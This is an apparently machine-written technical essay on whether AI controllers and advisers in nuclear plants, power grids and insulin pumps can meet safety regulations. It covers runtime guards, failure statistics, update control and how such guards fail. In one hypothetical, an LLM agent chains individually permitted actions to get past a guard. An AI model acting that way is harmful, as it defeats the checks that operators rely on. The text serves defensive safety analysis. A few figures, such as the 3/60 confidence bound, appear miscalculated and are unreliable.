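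An AI assistant that diagnosed a falling water level from live plant readings would fail the equivalent of the FDA's first and fourth criteria, because it would analyse a stream of measurements and operators might have only minutes to respond. Under the NRC's rules, a plant could probably install the same assistant as an extra display without prior approval. The FDA's approach is better on this point because it considers whether a person can check the advice. But it focuses mainly on whether clinicians could check, rather than whether they would, and the FDA suggests usability testing only in some cases. The radiologists in the mammography experiment could examine each image themselves, but many still followed wrong suggestions.

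### What the FDA asks of a device that acts

A closed-loop medical device measures something in the patient, calculates an adjustment and delivers the treatment itself. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that adjust anaesthetics, oxygen, blood-pressure drugs and insulin. These devices work like the controller on a water tank, but patients are harder to control because two people can respond differently to the same dose and one person's response can change during the day.

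The FDA recommends that developers follow IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for these controllers, or an equivalent method. Developers specify how fast the controller reaches its target, how far it may overshoot and how it handles disturbances. They also design a fallback mode for faults and record what the controller does.

The FDA treats complacency, automation bias, loss of situation awareness and loss of skill as hazards that the maker has to manage, alongside faulty sensors and software. It also describes how automatic control can hide a worsening problem, which Bainbridge identified in industrial plants. If a controller keeps a bleeding patient's blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug, the pressure alarm stays silent and nobody has to change the dose by hand, so the staff may miss the bleeding. The FDA recommends that the device show how much drug it is delivering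 and warn the user when it nears its limits.

If a device's instructions depend on the user to recognise a danger and intervene, the FDA wants test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. This is similar to the nuclear rule for a credited human action, but the FDA doesn't suggest a time margin. The FDA adds that simulations may not reveal how people will misuse automation, so manufacturers may have to test the device in real clinical use.

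The 2023 guidance isn't binding, and it leaves most questions about machine learning to discussions between each maker and the FDA. A maker should at least describe the model, its training, and how well the training data represent the intended patients.

### One insulin dose, step by step

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose. Too much can make them lose consciousness, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids. The FDA created a category for software that doses insulin automatically when it authorised Tandem's Control-IQ in December 2019. *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets binding "special controls" for this software, which require, among other things, clinical data, a test of whether users can operate it safely, and a record of every command and alarm.

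Omnipod 5, made by Insulet, is in the same category. Its insulin pump is a pod worn on the skin. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes the version that Insulet tested, which works as follows:

1. A separate glucose sensor on the body sends its readings to the pod by Bluetooth.
2. Every five minutes, software predicts where glucose is heading and increases, reduces or pauses the insulin. The user chooses a target between 110 and 150 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).
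3. The system alerts the user if glucose is low, the sensor is out of range, or insulin delivery reaches its maximum.
4. If no sensor data arrive for 20 minutes, the pod delivers no more than a background rate set in advance. It returns to full automatic dosing when it gets a valid reading.
5. The user can switch to manual mode at any time. Users must complete training before they start, and must see and hear well enough to recognise the alerts.

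A simplified dose calculation, which is not Omnipod's own, shows why the software needs limits:

$$u = \frac{\hat{G} - G_{\text{target}}}{S} - I$$

Here $\hat{G}$ is the predicted glucose, $S$ is how far one unit of insulin lowers it, and $I$ is the insulin already given that has yet to act. Suppose the prediction is 210 mg/dL, the target is 110 and $S$ is 50. The person needs two units, but if 1.5 units have yet to act, the correct dose is 0.5. A controller that ignored $I$ might give two units in each of three cycles before the first dose had much effect. Those six units could lower glucose by 300 mg/dL, more than the person has. The FDA therefore recommends considering a limit on total delivery that includes insulin the body has not yet responded to. Separate software that enforced this limit would be a runtime guard.

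The 20-minute fallback protects against missing readings but not false ones. The medicine hydroxyurea can make the sensor read too high, so the pod gives too much insulin. The low-glucose alert uses the same sensor, so it may not sound. Under the label, people who take hydroxyurea should not use automatic dosing. A finger-prick test would give an independent reading, much as a separate level instrument would in a nuclear plant.

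### What happened in trials and in use

Insulet's main trial followed 240 people at 17 American clinics for 13 weeks. The table compares their results with those from two weeks on their usual treatment.

| Share of time | Aged 6–13, before | Aged 6–13, with Omnipod 5 | Aged 14–70, before | Aged 14–70, with Omnipod 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (average) | 52.5% | 68.0% | 64.7% | 73.9% |
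| The same, midnight to 6 a.m. | 55.3% | 78.1% | 64.3% | 78.1% |
| Glucose below 70 mg/dL (median) | 1.38% | 1.48% | 2.00% | 1.09% |

The gains were larger at night, when most users would have been asleep and unable to approve each dose, which is a strong argument for letting this machine act by itself. But the trial had no separate control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the attention and training participants received.

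Three people had severe low glucose, which the FDA summary does not attribute to the automatic dosing. One had ketoacidosis, probably because insulin was not entering the body properly at the infusion site. The trial covered about 60 person-years. If the dosing software caused no severe harm in that time, its true rate of severe harm could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

$$\frac{3}{60} = 0.05$$

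or one case for every 20 people using it for a year. The trial was therefore good evidence of benefit, but only wider use could reveal rare faults.

The most harmful fault reported here was mechanical. Some Omnipod 5 pods had a small tear in an internal tube, so insulin leaked inside the pod, sometimes without an alarm. By 17 April 2026 Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026). Like the lamp at Three Mile Island, the pod's delivery record could show what had been commanded but not whether it had happened. The glucose sensor still worked, so a user could notice that glucose stayed high despite more insulin. The FDA told users not to rely only on alarms.

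Software defects can make insulin pumps deliver or stop insulin when they shouldn't. In some Tandem pumps, a defect could trigger an unexpected automatic dose when the pump was paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*. A separate defect in Tandem's Mobi pump could make the software falsely detect a motor failure and stop the insulin. Mugglehead's *FDA issues recall notice for Tandem Mobi insulin pumps* reports more than 17,700 affected pumps, four serious injuries and no deaths. Stopping a pump that still works is dangerous if the patient needs insulin, even though stopping is the obvious response to a broken motor.

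Alarms can also fail outside the pump. In February 2025 the FDA warned that some smartphone users had not received or not heard diabetes alerts that they thought they had set up correctly. The missed alerts may have contributed to serious harm in some cases, including death, according to AONL (2025), an organisation of nursing leaders. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators also did not receive alarms that they thought were working.

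These reports show that a closed-loop system can fail at the tube, the phone or the connection to a new sensor even if its dosing algorithm is sound. They don't show that people would have been safer dosing by hand, and they don't give injury rates because they don't include how long people used the affected devices.

### Approving updates in advance

A maker normally needs new FDA authorisation before significantly changing a device. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get specified future changes approved along with the original device. The FDA's current guidance on these plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.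 A change outside the plan may still need a new application.

In May 2025, the FDA cleared Control-IQ+, a newer Tandem controller for automated insulin dosing, with such a plan, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025). The public entry does not list the changes the plan allows, so outsiders can't judge from it how much freedom Tandem has to change the controller.

For a nuclear plant's AI assistant, a plan might allow engineers to retrain the model once a year on new plant data, without changing its inputs or its list of possible diagnoses. They would run the old and new versions on the same simulated faults and reject the new one if it did worse on any important type of fault. Crews would then try it on a simulator, including in scenarios where it gives wrong advice. Adding a sensor, or letting the assistant move a valve, would need a separate review.

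This would handle the paperwork better than it handled the evidence. Suppose the old version misses 1% of faults and engineers want to detect an increase to 2%. With separate test cases for each version, an 80% chance of detecting it, and the usual 5% false-alarm rate, they need roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.01\times0.99+0.02\times0.98)}{(0.02-0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

cases per version. Running both versions on the same cases could reduce that number. A simulator could supply enough cases, but a rare fault missing from the simulations would also be missing from the test. The G7 defect is a reminder to test an update with every sensor and pump it will work with.

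The NRC could approve such a plan as part of a licence amendment. For an assistant that needs no prior approval, the plan would still commit the engineers to a test before they saw the results, though it would not save the plant an application. American grid rules don't generally require a regulator to approve an AI adviser, so the regulator would have no approval to grant in advance. NERC would first have to require companies to test each model's advice as well as the security of its software.

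### How far the comparison goes

A faulty insulin pump directly endangers one person. A bad software update can affect thousands of pumps, but one patient's injury doesn't cause another's. On a power grid, one wrong action can overload the next line and spread the failure to people who have nothing to do with the AI system.

Medical regulators also get much more data than nuclear regulators do. A fault that causes serious harm once in 10,000 years of use would cause about ten injuries a year among 100,000 pump users, enough for a regulator to notice. Across the 94 American reactors, a fault with the same rate would cause serious harm about once a century. Regulators can approve a pump on limited trial evidence and keep collecting data. The FDA did this when it required an existing Control-IQ study to include children aged 6 to 13, according to Innolitics' *Control-IQ Technology* (2020). A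 nuclear regulator can't wait for accidents to reveal the error rate, though it could collect reports of wrong advice that operators caught.

A person wearing an insulin pump gets the benefit as well as the risk, and would face serious risks from diabetes without it. People living near a reactor haven't individually agreed to an experiment with its controls, and the conventional controller that an AI would replace may already work well. A new AI controller in a plant therefore needs stronger evidence before use than an insulin pump does, even though there will be far less operating experience to draw on.

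## Can current AI systems be shown to meet these requirements?

Nobody appears to have shown that an AI system is reliable enough to perform a nuclear safety function by itself, and testing alone probably can't show it. Engineers have a better chance of showing that a system is safe if they put simple equipment between the AI and the plant, because they can then base most of the safety case on that equipment. AI that only gives advice is easier to approve, but its safety depends on operators catching its mistakes, and developers have rarely tested whether operators do.

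### How much testing would be enough?

Suppose an AI system fails with probability $p$ each time the plant needs it, and each test is independent of the others. It passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$ if a system that bad would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. This requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

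Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 tries takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,400. If engineers fix the fault behind a failure, they have a new version and must start the count again.

For equipment that runs all the time, engineers count hours instead. Showing that it fails less than once per million hours takes about 3 million hours without a failure, or 342 years on one unit. If all 94 American reactors ran the same unchanged model, they could collect those hours in about 3.6 years. If the developer replaced the model every six months, each version would run for at most 412,000 hours in total, enough to show only that it fails less than about seven times per million hours.

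Some of the evidence about an old version might carry over to a new one. With ordinary software, engineers can compare two programs and find the parts a change could affect. Retraining can alter every number in a neural network, so it is much harder to tell which old results still hold.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the demands the AI will face in the plant. Suppose one real demand in 1,000 involves a combination of faults that the simulator doesn't include, and the AI gets half of those wrong. Those cases alone give it a failure rate of one in 2,000, five times the limit, yet it could still pass all 30,000 tests. Running the simulator for longer would not reveal the problem. For similar reasons, ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) recommends assuming that existing training data are no longer adequate when an AI system moves to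 a new operation.

The more basic problem with language models is that they make too many mistakes. Demonstrating the nuclear target of one failure in a million would take about 3 million tests. A system that is right 94% of the time, as in Bye's example, makes its first mistake by about the 17th test on average, so a short test is enough to rule it out. Bye's 94% is an illustration rather than a measurement. Some narrow ML models do far better, and long tests are worth running only for those.

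In 2024 the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote that no method existed to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail within a system. They also considered most AI systems too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of their safety. The formula above does give a figure for any fixed model, but that figure describes failures under test conditions, and a safety case needs one for the plant. No nuclear regulator appears to have adopted a method since 2024 for deriving the plant figure from the test figure.

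Testing alone can't show that conventional software meets the requirements either. Engineers combine it with hazard analysis, redundancy, code analysis and monitoring in service, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Code analysis is much less useful for a trained model, so the three regulators suggest that much of the assurance may have to come from the equipment around the AI.

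### A mock safety review

*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a trial safety review of an AI system by the NRC and two American national laboratories, Argonne and Sandia. Argonne prepared a mock application, and Sandia developed a way to evaluate it.

The application concerned PRO-AID, a tool that diagnoses faults in a system for purifying liquid sodium, which cools some advanced reactors. The system is part of an experimental facility at Argonne. It includes a cold trap, which cools the sodium until impurities solidify and can be removed. PRO-AID compares sensor readings with the predictions of a physics model that engineers have calibrated on past data. It treats any mismatch as a symptom, then ranks the possible faults with Bayes' rule:

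$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{symptoms}) = \frac{P(\text{symptoms}\mid\text{fault})\,P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{symptoms})}$$

Suppose the cold trap seems too warm and only two faults could explain it. Engineers estimate a 2% chance that the sensor has drifted, which would produce this symptom half the time, and a 1% chance of a cooling failure, which would produce it 90% of the time. The tool then ranks sensor drift slightly ahead, by 53% to 47%. If the engineers had put the chance of a cooling failure at 2%, it would have led by 64% to 36%. The ranking can therefore depend on numbers the engineers estimated before any symptoms appeared.

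The evaluation had two steps, both covering the same five subjects. Reviewers would first check whether the application was complete enough to review, then evaluate the safety of the whole system. For the first step, Sandia used a four-level scale from *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025).

| Subject | Level 1 | Level 4 | Question in the safety evaluation |
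|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | Known with high confidence and tested with users | How well does the model do its task? |
| Bias and robustness | Not considered | Tested continuously | Will it surprise people once it is in use? |
| Transparency | Black box | Users understand accurately how it reaches its results | Is the model correct? |
| Safety and security | Unknown | High confidence in its integrity | Could someone subvert the model or its infrastructure? |
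| Usability | No interface for users | Adapts to the user and the task | Could it lead people to make unsafe decisions? |

A system reaches level 2 for performance if its developers have tested it on a similar task. For level 3, they must test it systematically on the intended task and estimate the uncertainty. Level 4 also requires them to measure how well people do their own work when using it, and few control-room tools could meet that requirement today.

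The scale measures how much developers know about their system, not how good it is, a point Steinmetz and colleagues make about performance in particular. A tool that was wrong a third of the time could score highly if its developers had measured that error rate precisely. This is reasonable for a readiness check, but safety evaluators still have to decide whether the error rate is acceptable.

Reviewers asked about Argonne's method, such as how it had divided its data between training and testing and how it had verified the physics model. They also asked how the tool's accuracy varied with each input and what happened when someone removed a faulty sensor. The longest list of questions concerned use in a plant. Reviewers asked how Argonne would set the detection threshold and the prior probabilities, decide when to recalibrate, and fit the tool into maintenance procedures.

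Vilim and colleagues concluded that developers should think about deployment much earlier, and that applicants would prepare better applications if they knew the criteria in advance. They also warned that the most accurate model may not make the safest system. For example, a slightly less accurate tool that clearly flags uncertain outputs could be safer than one that gives no warning.

Vilim and colleagues left the hardest question for future work, which is how accurate the AI must be given its effect on the safety of the system. They did not report whether PRO-AID passed. PRO-AID is also an unusually favourable case, because its physics model gives reviewers something to check that a neural network would not.

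The laboratories expected to publish a full report in early 2026. In February, Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne helps nuclear industry embrace AI to speed up licensing* still described the regulatory review as under way. Staff discussed a draft in March, but the final report does not appear to be public.

A separate international exercise reached similar conclusions. Regulators, plant owners and developers built a mock safety case for AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). They considered using the AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits. For decisions with such high stakes, they thought explaining the AI's output would not be enough. They also wanted independent barriers, such as a physics model that corroborates the output, and tight boundaries to keep the AI within the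 conditions it was trained on. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists standards for verifying AI among future work.

The NRC is still deciding what to require, even of AI that monitors equipment. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a possible framework for assessing autonomy, reliability and explainability. A related approach would vary the level of scrutiny according to the component's importance, the monitoring tool's function, the consequences of an error and how proven the technology is.

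At the same meeting, the company Metroscope presented a diagnostic tool that it says is 90% reliable for steam cycles and used at more than 80 plants. In one case, its software found three drain valves that had stayed open after start-up, and closing them recovered 6 megawatts. A 90% success rate is useful for this job because a wrong diagnosis mostly wastes some of an engineer's time, but it would be far too low for a tool that operators relied on to find a reactor coolant leak.

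### Confining an AI controller

If engineers can't show that an AI controller is reliable enough, they can try to make its failures harmless. A common way to do this is the Simplex architecture, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains. With a separate protection system behind it, it works as follows:

1. The AI proposes a command.
2. A runtime guard checks whether the command would keep the plant within safe limits.
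3. If it wouldn't, a conventional controller takes over.
4. The protection system remains separate and shuts down the plant if a limit is crossed anyway.

The guard has to act before the plant reaches a limit, because the conventional controller that serves as the backup needs time to correct the problem. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can still keep the system safe from that point. A plant can be within all its limits and already be in a state that is not recoverable.

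Take an AI controller for the water level in a steam generator. Suppose the protection system shuts down the reactor at a level of 25%. The guard could allow a command only if

$$L - r\,(\Delta t + \tau) > 25$$

where $L$ is the present level, $r$ is how fast it would fall, $\Delta t$ is the time until the next check, and $\tau$ is how long the conventional controller needs to stop the fall. If the AI's command would lower the level by half a percentage point per second, the guard checks every second and the conventional controller needs 19 seconds, the level could fall by 10 points. The guard would therefore allow the command at 45% but reject it at 35%.

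*GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating engineering and operations with AI agents, includes a similar arrangement for a reactor. When an action would violate a hard limit, a physics-based fallback takes over and the system alerts the human supervisor. The physics-based check is designed differently from the AI, so one error is less likely to affect both.

The conventional controller doesn't have to perform as well as the AI, but it must be able to make the plant safe. That could be difficult for Bye's chemical tank, where engineers could not use a PID controller even as the backup. They would need a simpler safe action, such as closing the inlet, and would have to check that it didn't cause problems elsewhere.

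*Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) provides some experimental evidence on what a safety filter contributes. Researchers trained several controllers to imitate a slower model-predictive controller for reactor load following, then added a filter that checked the safety of each proposed sequence of commands. One controller imitated the original more accurately than the others, but the filter rejected proposals from all of them at almost the same rate, probably because a few difficult situations caused most rejections. The quality of control still depended on the learned controller. The filter relied on an accurate simulation model, and approving one step did not guarantee that a safe next step would exist.

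### Confining an AI that switches power lines

On a grid, before any breaker moves, a guard can run the power-flow study that a system operator would otherwise run. In the earlier example of two lines supplying a city, line B can carry 850 megawatts. If line A failed, the arrangement the AI proposes would put about 778 megawatts on line B, instead of 920. If the results are within limits for this and every other important failure, the guard lets the command through. Otherwise it keeps the present arrangement and alerts the system operator. The protective relays work as before.

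Keeping the grid's present arrangement is a weaker fallback than using a conventional controller for a water level, because it leaves the possible overload for someone to fix. That is acceptable if the operator has half an hour, but not if a line is already overheating. Engineers would then need a fallback that relieves the overload, such as an approved scheme that disconnects some generation.

The check also takes time. If the network has 2,000 important components and the check runs one simulation per component, at a hundredth of a second each, it takes 20 seconds. During the Iberian blackout, that would have been about a third of the time between the start of the voltage rise and the first large disconnection.

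In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), a learned policy chose the strategy and fixed rules filtered its actions. The combination also worked on a large grid that had not appeared in training. This is encouraging, because physical limits also apply to unfamiliar grids. But success in a competition simulator is weak evidence that the rules would have accurate data in a real control room.

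### Where confinement breaks down

A faulty sensor can cause errors in the guard as easily as in the AI. If the level instrument reads 10 points too high, the guard steps in when the display shows 35%, but the true level is already 25% and the reactor is shutting down. If the conventional controller uses the same instrument, it won't add enough water either. On the grid, suppose a faulty meter leads the model to predict that line B will carry 420 megawatts after the switching, when it will really carry 500. Losing line A would then put about 858 megawatts on B, and the guard would have approved an overload. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls this a common-cause failure, because the guard and the AI share a corrupted input.

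A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the AI proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 demands and the guard misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through once in a million demands. Engineers could establish each rate with about 3,000 tests, instead of the 3 million they would need for the AI alone. But if a shared sensor misleads both once in 100,000 demands, the total becomes roughly

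$$0.001 \times 0.001 + 0.00001 = 0.000011$$

or eleven times the target. Giving the guard its own sensor would do far more good than improving the AI.

The guard's model of the plant may also be wrong, and a mathematical proof that its software is correct doesn't help in that case. If a worn valve makes the conventional controller take 39 seconds instead of 19, the level could fall from 35% to 15%, well below the shutdown limit. A less obvious error involves steam generators, where cold water makes steam bubbles collapse, so the measured level can fall at first even though the amount of water is rising. A guard that ignored this effect could take control away from an AI that was acting correctly.

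A guard can also take control away from the AI needlessly. A guard that checks every second makes about 31.5 million checks a year, so if noise causes a false rejection once in 10 million checks, this will happen about three times a year. It may be only a nuisance if the conventional controller takes over smoothly, but a guard that shut down the reactor instead would cause about three unnecessary shutdowns a year. Engineers could prevent most false rejections by requiring three bad readings in a row, but this would add two seconds to the response, so the guard would have to step in one percentage point earlier.

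Engineers can allow for these uncertainties by tightening the limits, but tighter limits restrict what the AI can usefully do. To allow for the worn valve, the guard would have to reject the same command at 45%. If the plant normally runs at 50%, the AI can do little that the conventional controller couldn't. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which simple checks run quickly but become overcautious when their safety conditions are restrictive.

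Tight limits can make a grid less safe. Suppose engineers lower the limit on line B from 850 to 750 megawatts to allow for faulty meters. The guard now rejects a proposed arrangement that would put 778 megawatts on B and keeps the present one, which would put 920 on it. The guard would work better if it also compared the proposed arrangement with the present one.

Confinement should also make updates easier. If the safety case rests on the guard, developers can retrain the AI without repeating the whole argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this separation the promise of the architecture, but warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems breaks it. The separation could fail in the calculation above, because the one-in-a-million result depends on how often the AI proposes something dangerous. If a retrained version does so ten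 times as often, the combined rate also rises tenfold, even though the guard hasn't changed. To remain valid after any update, a safety case has to assume that the AI may propose the worst possible command every time.

### Four kinds of system against five requirements

The nuclear, grid, aviation, medical and European rules differ in detail but share five broad requirements. People should be able to predict what a system will do, have evidence that it is reliable enough, understand its output, stop it in time, and control any changes to it. The table shows how far each kind of system can meet these requirements today.

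| System | Predictable behaviour | Proven reliability | Intelligible output | Timely override | Controlled change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional automation | Yes | Yes, with backups | Usually | If there is time | Yes |
| Fixed ML advice | Partly | Evidence missing | Partly | Possible, but evidence missing | Yes |
| Learned controller | Partly | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | By a guard; evidence missing for people | Yes if fixed, no if it keeps learning |
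| LLM agent | No | No | Partly | Evidence missing | Only if the plant controls every part |

**Predictable behaviour.** A PID controller follows a known formula, while a fixed ML model gives repeatable outputs that may be wrong when the inputs are unfamiliar. A learned controller has the same weakness, and each of its commands also changes the conditions for the next one, so a small error can move the plant into conditions the training didn't cover. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) similarly argues that in reactor control, the physical consequences of a model's actions matter, not how plausible its estimates are. An LLM agent is the least predictable of the four because it accepts almost any input and can choose among many sequences of actions.

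Conventional automation has a long operating record and a design that engineers can analyse, which helps to show that it is reliable, though important digital systems may still need a different kind of backup. Metroscope's 90% figure shows that a diagnostic tool can be useful, but it comes from the seller and falls far short of what a safety function would need. Researchers have studied neural networks for reactor control since at least the 1990s. Several recent studies found that reinforcement learning followed changes in power better than a PID controller with fixed settings, but better average control is not evidence of a very low failure rate. Language models make mistakes often enough for ordinary tests to find them, and the methods for evaluating them in nuclear plants are new. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, July 2026) proposed one such method.

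**Intelligible output.** The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic of conventional circuits and recognise when one malfunctions. Even a simple display can mislead, though, as the lamp at Three Mile Island did. Advice from fixed ML models varies in how intelligible it is. According to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, PRO-AID can show which readings disagree with its physics model, and a language model then explains the result in plain words, using only the tool's data and models. A neural network on its own gives operators much less to check. An operator can see which valve a learned controller is moving but may not be able to tell why, and nobody appears to have tested whether licensed crews can follow such a controller. An LLM agent can explain itself fluently, but Steinmetz and colleagues note that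 such explanations often don't match how the model produced its output.

**Timely override.** Operators have overridden conventional automation for decades, and a safety case can count on them to do so if they have enough time. They can also ignore an AI adviser, but too few experiments have given licensed crews wrong AI advice to show how often they would. A guard can override a learned controller within a second, but projects such as ACORN have not yet tested whether people can do so in time. A guard may be less effective against an LLM agent, because a series of commands can be dangerous even if each is acceptable alone. For example, an agent might take one of two pumps out of service, which the guard allows, and an hour later start a test that needs both. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) advises against giving such systems unconstrained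 authority over safety-critical behaviour.

**Controlled change.** Plants already review changes to equipment. Those reviews would suit a fixed ML model, perhaps with a plan like the FDA's for medical devices, but not a controller that keeps learning. An LLM agent can change in more ways than either. Its supplier may replace the model, and the plant's staff may alter the agent's instructions, the documents it searches or the tools it can use. To control these changes, a plant would have to keep its own fixed copy of the model and treat an edit to the agent's instructions as seriously as a change to a valve controller.
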